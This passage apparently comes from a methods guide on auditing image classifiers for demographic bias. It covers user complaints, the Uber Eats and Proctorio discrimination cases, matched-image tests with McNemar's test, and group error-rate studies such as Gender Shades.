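Li and colleagues examined how people divided the labour in these two cases and two others. One was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as eighteenth-century European paintings and often made people of colour look white. The other was the Apple Card, a credit card whose customers complained that women received lower credit limits than their husbands. After filtering out irrelevant posts, the researchers had 17,984 tweets. They sorted 1,800 by hand into five roles and trained a program on those to sort the rest.

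| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supplying evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spreading information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Adding social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacting with emotion | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Number of tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
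| Number of participants | 10,160 | 2,286 | 1,226 | 1,687 |

The sorting program was correct about 88% of the time, so the large differences in the table are believable, but the shares below 1% mean little. The label "evidence" is also broad, and includes posts from many people who shared their Portrait AI pictures without intending to test anything.

In all four cases, the typical participant wrote one tweet. Nearly 70% of the tweets about Twitter's cropping expressed anger, surprise or ridicule, while about one in ten supplied evidence. Li and colleagues argue that the angry tweets were useful because they made the problem visible to journalists and to the people who could fix it. The accounts that tweeted most were rarely the ones whose tweets spread most widely. In three of the four cases, only one account ranked in the top ten on both measures.

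Portrait AI is the only one of the four cases in which users' complaints had little effect. Its Android app had more than a million installations, and users kept posting examples of its bias for about 20 months. The developer added a note apologising that the training portraits were mostly of Europeans and promising a fix, but had not delivered one when the researchers wrote. The ten accounts whose complaints drew the most response had 9,116 followers on average, compared with 42,460 for Twitter's cropping, 336,700 for ImageNet Roulette and 2.1 million for the Apple Card.

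The two cases are weak evidence that reach decides whether a complaint succeeds. A few large accounts inflate the average for the cropping case, where the median was 7,374 followers, not much above Portrait AI's 4,718. Twitter's staff could also see the complaints on their own platform, whereas Portrait AI seems to have had a single developer. Li and colleagues chose cases that had drawn a fair amount of attention, so their study doesn't cover complaints that nobody repeated.

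Researchers have built tools to organise this work. *WeAudit*, developed with AI practitioners and users, takes people through six activities (explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify), and *MIRAGE* shows the outputs of several image generators side by side. Both are for systems that generate pictures, so they would need adapting for classifiers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) identifies two limits of such auditing on generative systems. No fixed group of people can cover everything a user might ask for, and inventing harmful requests burdens the participants. That burden is lighter with a classifier of ordinary photographs, because testers need only harmless pictures and any offence is in the label.

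### People judged by a system they did not choose

A Twitter user could test how the site cropped photos by uploading another picture and looking at the preview. But a courier whose app rejects his face, or a student whose face exam software fails to detect, often sees only a refusal. They may not get a second attempt, a score or anyone else's result to compare with their own.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, started delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The company later required couriers to take selfies, which Microsoft software or human reviewers compared with their profile pictures. This was face matching, a different task from labelling an image. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022) records what he said happened on April 30, 2021. At 9:13 p.m., he received an email saying that Uber had suspended him permanently for sharing his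 account. At 11:56 p.m., another message said that he had failed the face check. He denied sharing the account and wrote back that "your algorithm by the looks of things is racist".

The next morning Uber repeated its decision, citing "continued mismatches". Manjang asked for a person to look at the photographs. A support agent assured him that Uber would never discriminate, and upheld the suspension.

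These messages became important evidence when Uber gave a different explanation after Manjang brought a claim for race discrimination. Citing its logs, Uber said that he had completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He had passed all 36 that he chose to have done by computer and failed one of the seven that he chose to have done by human reviewers, on December 1. Uber said it suspended him because its systems had also flagged four login attempts in late April, whose times and locations suggested that more than one person was using the account.

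Uber had already restored Manjang's access in September 2021 without telling him. Its reviewers could not confirm the failed check because, for privacy reasons, they no longer had access to the selfie. When the company later recovered the selfie, it decided that the image was dark but probably showed him.

Uber asked the tribunal to throw out the case because the log seemed to disprove Manjang's claim that a computer had rejected him. The judge refused. The log was "only one piece of the puzzle", and it contained no failed check that matched the message Manjang had received on April 30. Manjang's lawyers said the log omitted selfies that the app had rejected before asking for another. Uber's witness replied that the check had not worked in those attempts, and that they could not lead to suspension.

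That dispute affects what can be concluded from the 36 passes. If the app rejected dark or unclear selfies and requested new ones, a courier might need several attempts for each recorded pass. A record of passes alone would omit those extra attempts, even if some groups had to make them far more often than others.

Manjang obtained the rest of the information in stages. In February 2022 his lawyers asked for the pass rates of human and computer checks, the reason for the December check, the ethnic make-up and training of the reviewers, and an explanation of the flagged logins. Uber supplied some material in March and a set of his photographs in April. In October he sent the company more questions himself, and he received an answer in May 2023. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023) recounts what he learned. Uber's systems had required five checks from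 him in three days, some of them triggered by a rule called "Bounce", which flagged suspicious changes of device, time and place. Another rule, "McFly", suspended any courier who had four Bounce events and one earlier failed check.

One mistaken decision by human reviewers in December seems to have helped trigger an automatic suspension nearly five months later, which nobody could have worked out from a screenshot. Manjang's first explanation, that the face-matching software had rejected him, may well have been wrong, but Uber's own account of the facts supports his complaint that the suspension was unfair.

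The parties settled before trial, so no court decided whether the checks disadvantaged Black couriers. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reported that Manjang received a payment and still worked for Uber Eats. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had helped fund the case, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* that Uber admitted no liability. Another union had made a broader claim in 2021, alleging that hundreds of workers had lost their livelihoods and that darker-skinned workers were five times as likely to lose theirs, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system*. Testing that allegation would require the pass rates and suspensions of all couriers, which one worker's file does not contain.

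Dutch student Robin Pocornie's case ended less favourably, although the rules of proof helped her more. She had trouble getting into online exams at VU Amsterdam because Proctorio, the invigilation software, did not detect her face. Face detection only checks whether a face is present, so this case does not involve labelling either. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough reason to suspect discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) noted that the university had not disclosed how long other students took to log in.

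In October 2023 the institute found that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. The university had convinced it that her login problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*. The institute did find discrimination in how the university had handled her complaint, which had waited seven months. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, reports in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) that it analysed the university's statistics at the request of the Racism and Technology Center, which had assisted Pocornie. The group argued that the statistics did not prove the software free of discrimination, and objected that the institute had considered her case in isolation instead of asking how the software worked in general.

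In *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, a student researcher told VICE that Proctorio's face detection model missed Black faces more than half the time. Even if that figure is right, it does not establish why one student's login failed on one day. A record of repeated attempts, with and without glasses and on a second internet connection, might have shown the cause.

### What to save

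Evidence disappears quickly. Companies update models without notice, delete photographs and replace error messages with general ones. Someone who sees a suspicious output should save the following before posting about it or complaining:

- The original image file, exactly as uploaded. Messaging and social media apps often shrink pictures, and a screenshot is a different image that the classifier may label differently.
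- The exact output, including every label and confidence score, and the threshold if it is visible. A screenshot should show the whole screen. From an API, keep the complete response as text.
- The date and time, with the time zone. Manjang's messages could be compared with Uber's log because he knew when each had arrived.
- The app version, and the model's name if the company gives one. Without these, nobody can tell later whether the company fixed the fault or the first report was mistaken.
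- The device, its operating system and, for a live camera check, the lighting, the connection and anything worn on the face.
- The language of the app and the exact wording of any search or question. A label may be harmless in one language and insulting in another, and a general-purpose model may answer a reworded question differently.
- Every repeat run, including the ones that came out right. Note how many attempts there were and what changed between them.

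The right number of repeats depends on the system. For a fixed-label classifier, two or three runs of the same file are enough, and testing other photographs of the same person is more useful than further repeats. A general-purpose model needs more runs. If it gives an offensive answer on one try in six, a tester needs 17 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because (5/6)^17 is about 0.045. Reporting that 3 of 17 runs gave an offensive answer is far more useful than posting the worst answer.

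People locked out of work or an exam should keep every message from the company, a copy of each selfie if the app allows it, and a note of each time the app asked for another. They should ask for a human review in writing and request their own data early, while the company still has it. They should also save the first explanation they receive, even if it looks like standard text, because the company may later abandon it.

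### What user reports cannot show

User reports can show that a failure happened, and sometimes that it happens repeatedly, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many photographs were labeled correctly or how many people saw an error and said nothing. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the photographs from two groups, and each group uploads 100,000. Each group sees 1,000 errors. If the wrong labels for group A are silly, perhaps one error in 100 leads to a post, while insulting labels for group B might lead to a post one time in ten. The public then sees 10 complaints from group A and 100 from group B, although the error rates are the same. A group with a much higher error rate may also complain less because its members have stopped using the product.

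Many similar complaints don't settle whether a system is biased. The Apple Card complaints began when the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson reported a credit limit 20 times his wife's, and other customers soon told similar stories. About a year and a half later, New York's financial regulator concluded that there had been no unlawful discrimination against women. Critics thought the regulator's methods were inadequate, but more stories from customers could not have shown which side was right.

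Some failures are invisible to users. Twitter's cropping was unusually easy to catch because anyone could compare the preview with the full picture. If a photo library leaves some people out of the results for "doctor", the user sees a page of correct results and has no reason to look for the missing ones. If a filter wrongly rates a picture as racy and the platform shows it to fewer people, the person who posted it may think nobody liked it. To find these errors, someone has to see the classifier's scores or test it with pictures whose correct labels are already known.

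Users don't usually see each other's results. A courier whose app prompts him for five selfies in three days cannot tell whether his colleagues get one prompt or ten. Unions and support groups can collect such experiences, but people who have had trouble are more likely to respond.

Failures that affect small groups are the least likely to be reported publicly. Suppose a label appears on one in 20,000 photographs of a group. If a million members each upload 20 pictures, there will be about 1,000 incidents, and if one in 100 leads to a post, about ten people will complain in public. At the same rates, a group of 1,000 people can expect one incident, which will most likely go unreported. The people in the pictures also may not use the product, and may never see the labels it gives them.

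Having few followers, or writing in a language that the company's staff do not read, makes this worse. Companies can recruit testers instead of waiting for complaints. But according to *Whose Knowledge Counts* (2026), a project that designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, companies tend to rely on general crowdwork platforms, which may not produce the most useful audits. It also notes that researchers have paid less attention to tools for particular communities and the harms they experience than to tools for individual users.

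## Testing labels with matched images

A person who has found a bad label can look for its cause by changing one feature of the image and submitting it again. The two versions are matched images, which differ only in the feature under test, such as skin tone. If a fixed-label classifier gives them different labels, the edit caused the change. It is harder to establish which part of the edit was responsible and whether the same edit would change the labels of other images.

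### The thermometer and the gun

In spring 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that investigates automated systems, sent Google's labelling service photographs of people holding hand-held thermometers. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device", according to Kayser-Bril. In a follow-up on April 3, a tester used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. The service labelled it "gun", but changed the label to "monocular" when the tester laid a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand.

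By April 6 the service no longer returned "gun" for the hand. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result unacceptable and apologised. She said that Google had adjusted the confidence scores, and that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" but "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, who studied bias in automated systems at Delft University of Technology, tried several images herself. She thought the example might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias", and said nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing.

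The comparison of two people is weak evidence because their photographs differed in more than skin colour. The overlay is better evidence because it shows that recolouring this hand was enough to remove "gun" from this picture. But the new label, "monocular", is also wrong. A classifier with no good label for an unfamiliar object may give several poor labels similar scores, and then a small change of any kind can determine which of them appears. If the threshold were 50% and the score for "gun" fell from 52% to 49%, the label would disappear even though the score had barely changed.

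Google's evidence is also weak. Gun labels on light-skinned hands show that dark skin is not necessary for the error, but the error could still be twice as common on dark-skinned hands. Google gave no counts in its statement, so outsiders could not tell how large a difference its investigation would have missed. Balayn's images are too few to establish or rule out a difference. Kayser-Bril's explanation, that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, is a guess about data that Google had not released. After Google changed the scores, nobody outside the company could run a larger test on the old version.

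### From one pair to two hundred

A larger test of the thermometer could have gone like this:

1. Write down the hypothesis before seeing any results, for example that the service returns "gun", "firearm" or "weapon" more often when the hand is dark. Fix the threshold and the number of pairs as well. Leave out the photograph that raised the suspicion, because it is in the tester's hands only because it failed.
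2. Collect photographs of many different hands, thermometers and backgrounds. Ten edits of one hand are closer to one trial than to ten.
3. Make a dark and a light version of each photograph. Edit both, so that the test never compares an edited picture with an untouched one, and save them at the same size and compression.
4. Make a control version with an edit of the same size and strength somewhere else, such as on the wall.
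5. Send the versions of each photograph one after another in random order, then repeat the whole run. Google's labels changed within three days, so a tester who sent all the dark hands first and the light ones later might be comparing two different models. A general-purpose model also needs several runs per picture, with a rule set beforehand for combining them.
6. Count the pairs in which only the dark version gets the label, and the pairs in which only the light version does.

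Suppose that 200 invented pairs give these results:

| | Light version: "gun" | Light version: no "gun" |
|---|---|---|
| **Dark version: "gun"** | 12 | 18 |
| **Dark version: no "gun"** | 6 | 164 |

The service labels 30 of the dark versions "gun" (15%) and 18 of the light ones (9%). McNemar's test ignores the 176 pairs in which both versions got the same result, because they do not favour either side. That leaves 24 pairs that flipped. If skin tone made no difference, each of them would be as likely to flip one way as the other, like a tossed coin. The usual formula squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

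(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so 6.0 is fairly strong evidence of a difference. With so few flips, it is safer to calculate the probability directly from coin tosses. Twenty-four fair tosses split 18 to 6, or more unevenly, about 2.3% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 5% or less.

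AlgorithmWatch's hand is a single flipped pair, which is too little to show that labels tend to flip in one direction. Five flips in the same direction have a p-value of 6.3%, and six have one of 3.1%. A tester therefore needs at least six flipped pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, and if there are only six, all of them must go the same way. At the flip rate in the table, it would take about 50 photographs to get six flips, regardless of direction.

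### Why an overlay can mislead

McNemar's test accounts for chance, but not for anything the edit changed besides skin tone. A layer of salmon paint also flattens the texture of the skin, hides shadows between the fingers and alters the contrast between the hand and the object, so the result may not look much like a hand. Paint that spills over the edge of the thermometer changes the outline of the object the classifier is meant to label.

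The control edit in step 4 tests whether a change unrelated to skin tone also removes the label. In the invented test, 18 of the 30 dark hands labelled "gun" lost the label in the light version. If painting a patch of wall removes it from 16 of the same 30, the label was fragile and skin tone explains little of the change. If the painted wall removes it from only two, skin tone is a much more likely cause. Darkening the hands in photographs of light hands provides another check. If the classifier responds to skin tone, darkening should add the "gun" label. If any edit can disrupt the label, both lightening and darkening will tend to remove it.

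AlgorithmWatch used overlays again in a later case. Roy A., a Berlin lawyer who campaigns against discrimination, reported that his iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril recounts in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that a slight modification to one of the pictures removed the label. Apple's software labelled both versions "People", but labelled only the one with darker-skinned characters "Animal". Google's service labelled only the darker version "Mammals", though other labels, including "Human Body", were similar for both. AlgorithmWatch then tried other cartoon characters, and in most cases a dark overlay on the skin was enough for Google's service to label the character an animal.

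This is stronger evidence than the thermometer. The effect appeared in two companies' products and on several pictures, and the label appeared when a dark overlay was added to the skin as well as disappearing when the skin got lighter. A flat overlay also suits cartoons, whose skin is often a flat colour already. But "most cases" is not a count, Kayser-Bril describes no control edits, and results on drawings may not carry over to photographs. A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch said that her phone had labelled her children "Animal" too, so the label was not confined to dark skin. How much more often it was applied to Black people is unknown, but the label is insulting whatever the rate, for the same reason as in the Google Photos case. Google again called the result unacceptable and said it was investigating. Apple did not reply.

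### Edited, generated and real faces

Software can now change a face far more convincingly than an overlay can. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, collected about 64,500 web images of people in 129 occupations and trained a neural network to redraw the faces. For each image, the network made seven versions ranging from feminine to masculine, or five versions varying in race. It changed only the skin of the face, not the hair, clothes or background, and kept features such as smiling the same.

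The researchers sent these images to the labelling services of Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. For each label they calculated how often it appeared at each step of a scale from −2 (feminine) to 2 (masculine), divided that by its frequency for the gender-neutral face in the middle, and fitted a straight line. Google's label "Secretary" had a slope of −0.14, so its fitted frequency was 28% above the middle value at the feminine end and 28% below it at the masculine end. Amazon's "Attorney" had a slope of 0.113 and IBM's "scientist" one of 0.254, meaning both labels became more common as faces became more masculine. A few results contradicted stereotypes, such as IBM's "workman", which was slightly more common on feminine faces. The services generally responded less to race than to gender.

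Edited faces can still mislead. A masculine face with a woman's haircut is unusual, and the two ends of the scale fall outside the range of images the network was trained on. The network learned what makes a face masculine largely from photographs of celebrities, so its edits may reflect how celebrities groom themselves and wear make-up as well as gender.

In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) built a generator that produced entire faces of a chosen race and gender, and used the faces to test two companies' software for detecting faces and guessing gender. In face detection, which is a different task from labelling, IBM's software missed 16.9% of the Black faces and 4.0% of the Northeast Asian ones. When guessing gender, it was wrong on 9.0% of the Black faces and 20.0% of the Northeast Asian ones.

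An image generator can draw a man when asked for a woman, and a classifier that correctly labels the face male is then marked wrong. To check for this, McDuff and colleagues had five people look at 400 generated faces, 100 for each of four racial groups. Most of the five disagreed with the intended gender on seven faces. Even if all seven were Northeast Asian, they would make up 7% of that group, far too few to explain IBM's 20% error rate on it. They could, however, account for the entire 5.9% error rate of the other company, SightEngine, on the same group.

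Generated faces are also useful for finding failures. In one study, a program used earlier failures to choose each new face, favoring faces unlike those it had already tried. It found almost 50% more failures in 400 attempts than random sampling did. As with slice discovery, a fresh sample is then needed to measure how often the classifier fails.

Testing with real photographs avoids artificial faces, but the people in them differ in many other ways besides gender. Data scientists at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson tested services from Google, Microsoft and IBM on self-portraits of people in face masks. The services mislabeled masks as "duct tape" more often on women and as "facial hair" more often on men, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs*. Some of the men may have had beards showing around their masks, a difference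 that a matched pair of images would have ruled out.

One comparison suggests how much using unmatched photographs can affect measurements of bias. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photographs of people at work and used an image editor to give each person ten faces, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose a salary bracket for each picture, and did the same with an earlier collection of ordinary, unmatched photographs. They then measured how far each group's answers departed from the overall pattern, with zero meaning no difference. For Middle Eastern people, the result was 25.8 on the ordinary photographs and 2.1 on the matched ones. For Black people, it was 19.4 and 3.9.

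So clothes and backgrounds may account for much of what looks like a response to race, although the two collections also contain different people. The pattern did not hold for the question about education, where the figure for Black people was higher on the matched images, at 4.9 against 2.5.

Customers, however, send ordinary photographs. A person who gets an insulting label is no better off if their clothes or living room caused it rather than their face. Testers should use both edited images and real photographs if they can, because edited images are best for finding a cause and real photographs are best for finding out how often people encounter the problem.

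### True labels, chosen unequally

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, used official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress to test whether classifiers choose different correct labels for women and men. They couldn't photograph men and women who were identical except for gender, so they chose portraits that were already nearly uniform. The members all had the same job, wore business clothes, faced the camera and were photographed for the same purpose.

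The researchers first checked whether Google's labels were correct. Paid workers reviewed a sample of 9,250 pictures that the politicians had tweeted, and mostly agreed with the labels that Google scored at 75% or higher. The researchers then sorted the labels on the portraits into types and counted them, allowing for age, race and party.

| Labels per portrait | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traits and body | 5.3 | 1.8 |
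| Occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

Some of the women in the pictures had long hair and none of the men did, which explains part of the gap in labels for physical traits. To see how much this mattered, the researchers counted the men and women whose hair was visible. Women were about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, yet Google's service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. The only occupation label it gave to women more often than to men was "television presenter".

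Such a check can easily run into trouble, as it did with smiles. Google's service labelled more than 90% of the women and fewer than 25% of the men as smiling, while the researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. Despite this gap, they advise against using the smile label because their own judgments of borderline smiles were inconsistent.

Google's service also detected women less often than men. It detected a woman in 75.5% of the women's portraits and a man in 85.8% of the men's. Schwemmer and colleagues found similar gender patterns in Amazon's and Microsoft's services. Amazon's labels for the women included "girl" and "kid", although the youngest member was 34, and Microsoft's included "kitchen" when no kitchen was in the picture.

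*Gender Slopes* supports part of this with a different method. Schwemmer and colleagues found Amazon's labels "Attorney" and "Executive" on the men's portraits. When Joo and Kärkkäinen edited faces to look more masculine, those were the two Amazon labels that became more frequent. The edits did not change hair or clothes, so neither can explain the increase.

These findings come from old versions of the services, and Google removed its gender labels in 2020. But the portraits are public, so anyone can repeat the test on a current service. Later work has found unequal descriptions in models that write sentences. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) gave models parallel images of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in the same scene. In one scene, mPLUG-Owl described all four as threatening but mentioned possible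 gang violence only for the Black man. It also reported a handgun in his picture and a knife in the white woman's, though neither weapon was there.

### Ratings of women's bodies

Content ratings are harder to check, because people disagree about what is "racy". Abeba Birhane, an expert on large image collections, said in The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023) that the word has no single uncontested definition. A matched test partly avoids this difficulty, because the tester only has to check whether two comparable pictures get the same rating, not decide whether either is racy.

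Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through the content filters of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A medical picture showing how to examine a breast got Google's highest score for raciness, and Microsoft's filter classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence. Microsoft's filter gave a photograph of women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and a photograph of men in underwear a score of 14%.

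One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested himself. Bare-chested in long trousers, he scored below 22%. He scored 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when the bra was held beside him. His body was the same each time, so the bra raised the score. A filter that reacts to bras will flag more women than men, but testers will miss this bias if their matched images differ only in the face and show the same clothes.

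The Guardian also tried to show that such ratings reduce how many people see a picture. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the photograph of the women in underwear got eight views in an hour and the one of the men got 655. This comparison involves only two posts, and the journalists never saw LinkedIn's own scores. Readers' behaviour or the time of posting could have contributed to the gap. Microsoft said that its initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women but, like Google in its reply about the thermometer, gave no figures.

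In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three widely used filters for "not safe for work" images. The filters wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of ordinary daily activities. They also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people, so filters do not always work worst for darker-skinned people.

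The direction of the gender gap also varies between classifiers. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) compared older filters with multimodal models that give a decision and explain it in words. Two of the models were noticeably stricter with pictures of men. The Guardian's result therefore cannot replace a test of the filter a platform uses today.

Bias in a filter also distorts studies that use the filter to measure images. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) used Google's software to rate search results, and found that images for "Brazilian women" or "Thai women" were more likely to be rated racy than those for "American women". If the software gives some groups of women higher scores for the same clothes and pose, part of that difference comes from the software rather than the images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in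 its count of sexualised pictures from image generators.

### When the wording changes the answer

With a general-purpose model, the tester chooses a question as well as a picture, and either can produce the result. Chen and colleagues asked five multimodal models about their edited photographs in several formats. When they showed OpenAI's GPT-5 two versions of the same person and asked who looked more educated, it tended to choose the man. When they showed it one portrait at a time and asked for a level of education, it rated the women higher. The questions concerned the same attribute and used the same set of images. (GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models have replaced it.)

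Asking a model to choose between two pictures can also exaggerate a small preference. A model that very slightly favours one face may pick it every time, just as Twitter's cropping program always took the higher of two nearly equal scores. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who earned more, it chose the same group almost every time in 79% of the pairings between groups. The models tended to favour men on this kind of question, but favoured women when asked which person they would feel more comfortable approaching.

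The researchers asked the model about every pair twice, swapping the pictures' positions the second time, and kept only consistent answers. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused. Discarding refusals is risky if a model refuses more often for one group, so a tester should count them by group first.

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested SteerViT, a research model that highlights the part of an image matching a prompt, using the same images with different prompts. Each image showed four people in a grid, identical except for race, and the researchers rotated them through all four positions. They then prompted the model to find something the image did not show. An unbiased model would choose each person 25% of the time.

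When prompted with "the man" and shown four women, the model chose the Black woman 75.6% of the time, 37 points more often than when prompted with "the person" (38.4%). It also chose the Black person 12.8 points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog." The dog prompt is the control because it also names an animal that isn't in the picture, but has no comparable racist history.

The model chose the Black person 9.2 points more often for crime words than for occupations on the synthetic faces, but only 2.6 points more often on real photographs of groups. Four other models did not show this effect on the synthetic faces. Findings about one multimodal model therefore don't reliably apply to others, and an effect measured on synthetic people may be smaller on real ones.

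Malik and colleagues asked about 100 personality traits in five wordings, from "Is the person in the image [trait]?" to "Can this person be described as [trait]?". A tester who uses several wordings may be tempted to report only the one that gives the largest gap, so testers should choose the wordings in advance and report the result for each.

### Thousands of labels at once

Testing many labels creates the same temptation on a larger scale. If a tester compares dark and light versions on 1,000 common labels, and skin tone affects none of them, up to about 50 labels will look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. In the invented thermometer test, the p-value of 2.3% is evidence of a real difference because the tester named "gun" beforehand. If the tester had found "gun" by scanning 1,000 labels for differences, the result could easily be due to chance.

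In their bias score, Malik and colleagues count a trait as biased if any of the five wordings gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the five tests were independent, an unbiased model would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of at least one false alarm on each trait, so it would score about 23 out of 100 instead of the ideal 0. If the wordings always agreed, it would score about 5. The models' scores of 98 and above are far too high for chance to explain. But with 5,010 images, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, and the score does not distinguish them from large ones.

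The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, each p-value must be below 0.00005, which requires at least 16 flipped pairs, all in the same direction, instead of six. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real differences.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Azizi and colleagues used for their main results, allows a few false alarms so that the tester can find more real effects. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00005, the second with 0.0001, the third with 0.00015 and so on. The tester finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit and reports its label and every label ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported labels should be false alarms. Joo and Kärkkäinen instead listed only labels with a p-value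 below 0.001 and a slope steeper than 0.03, and the slope cutoff removed effects too small to matter.

A tester with plenty of photographs can split them in half, search one half for suspicious labels and test only those labels on the other half. Combining near-synonyms such as "gun", "firearm" and "weapon" before the test also reduces the number of comparisons. Labels that flip fewer than six times cannot reach significance under any of these methods. If such a label is an insult, the tester can still report it as an individual incident.

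## Measuring error rates by group with a purpose-built test set

To measure how often a classifier is wrong about real people in each group, a tester needs photographs of many people from each group and the correct label for each photograph. Matched images can't provide this measurement, because they only show whether changing one feature of a picture changes its label. Existing photo collections seldom include enough people from the groups that classifiers get wrong most often, so testers often build their own. *Gender Shades* is the best-known example, and it gives enough detail for readers to recalculate many of its results.

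### The Gender Shades procedure

Buolamwini and Gebru ran their test in April and May 2017. They worked as follows:

1. They chose three services that guess gender from a face. Microsoft and IBM had large market shares and public demonstrations, while Google offered no public gender classifier. The researchers added Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to work best on their own populations.
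2. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, one portrait per person. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.
3. Three people, including the two researchers, labelled each portrait by gender and by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The gender labels relied on names, titles and appearance.
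4. They called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. Combined with gender, this gave four groups, which the published percentages put at 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.
5. They sent the portraits to each service and compared its answers with the labels.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
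| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Error gap (points) | 20.8 | 33.8 | 34.4 |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's was the most accurate overall, and it still got about one in five of them wrong. The Face++ results show why the researchers tested skin type and gender together. Its error rate for darker-skinned people was 16.5%, but nearly all of those errors were on women. Darker-skinned men had the lowest error rate of the four groups, which a test by skin type alone would have hidden.

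None of the six countries in the test set is in Asia, so the researchers could not use it to answer the question that led them to include Face++. They sent the results to the companies, and a follow-up audit in 2018 tested updated versions of the services.

### What the error rate counts

The paper defines its error rate as "1-PPV". PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right. For the label "female", it would be the share of faces labelled female that belong to women. A subgroup error rate answers a different question, namely how many of the women the classifier got wrong. The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct IBM's results for darker-skinned people:

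| | Labelled female | Labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| **271 women** | 177 | 94 |
| **318 men** | 38 | 280 |

IBM's classifier got 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women wrong, which is the 34.7% error rate reported in the paper. But it labelled 215 darker faces female, and 38 of those were men, so the true value of 1 − PPV is 17.7%. The true PPV is 82.3%, which the paper lists as the "true positive rate". The two names appear to have been swapped. The paper's explanation supports this, because it says a high true positive rate for women means that a "female" label is likely to be correct, which is what PPV measures.

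Readers can also check a table like this without reconstructing any counts. If each rate is the share of a group that the classifier got wrong, the average of the rates, weighted by group size, must equal the overall error rate. IBM's four rates have a weighted average of 12.1%, which matches its overall error rate, while the true values of 1 − PPV average 11.7%. The headline figures are therefore correct error rates mislabeled as 1 − PPV, but anyone who used that definition in a new audit would measure something else.

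Evaluators must also choose how to count faces that a service does not detect. IBM's error rates all correspond to whole numbers of people in the four groups, but Microsoft's 20.8% does not. Out of 271 women, 56 errors would be 20.7% and 57 would be 21.0%. Face++'s 34.5% doesn't match a whole number either. The likely explanation is that these two services found no face in a few portraits and that the calculation left those portraits out.

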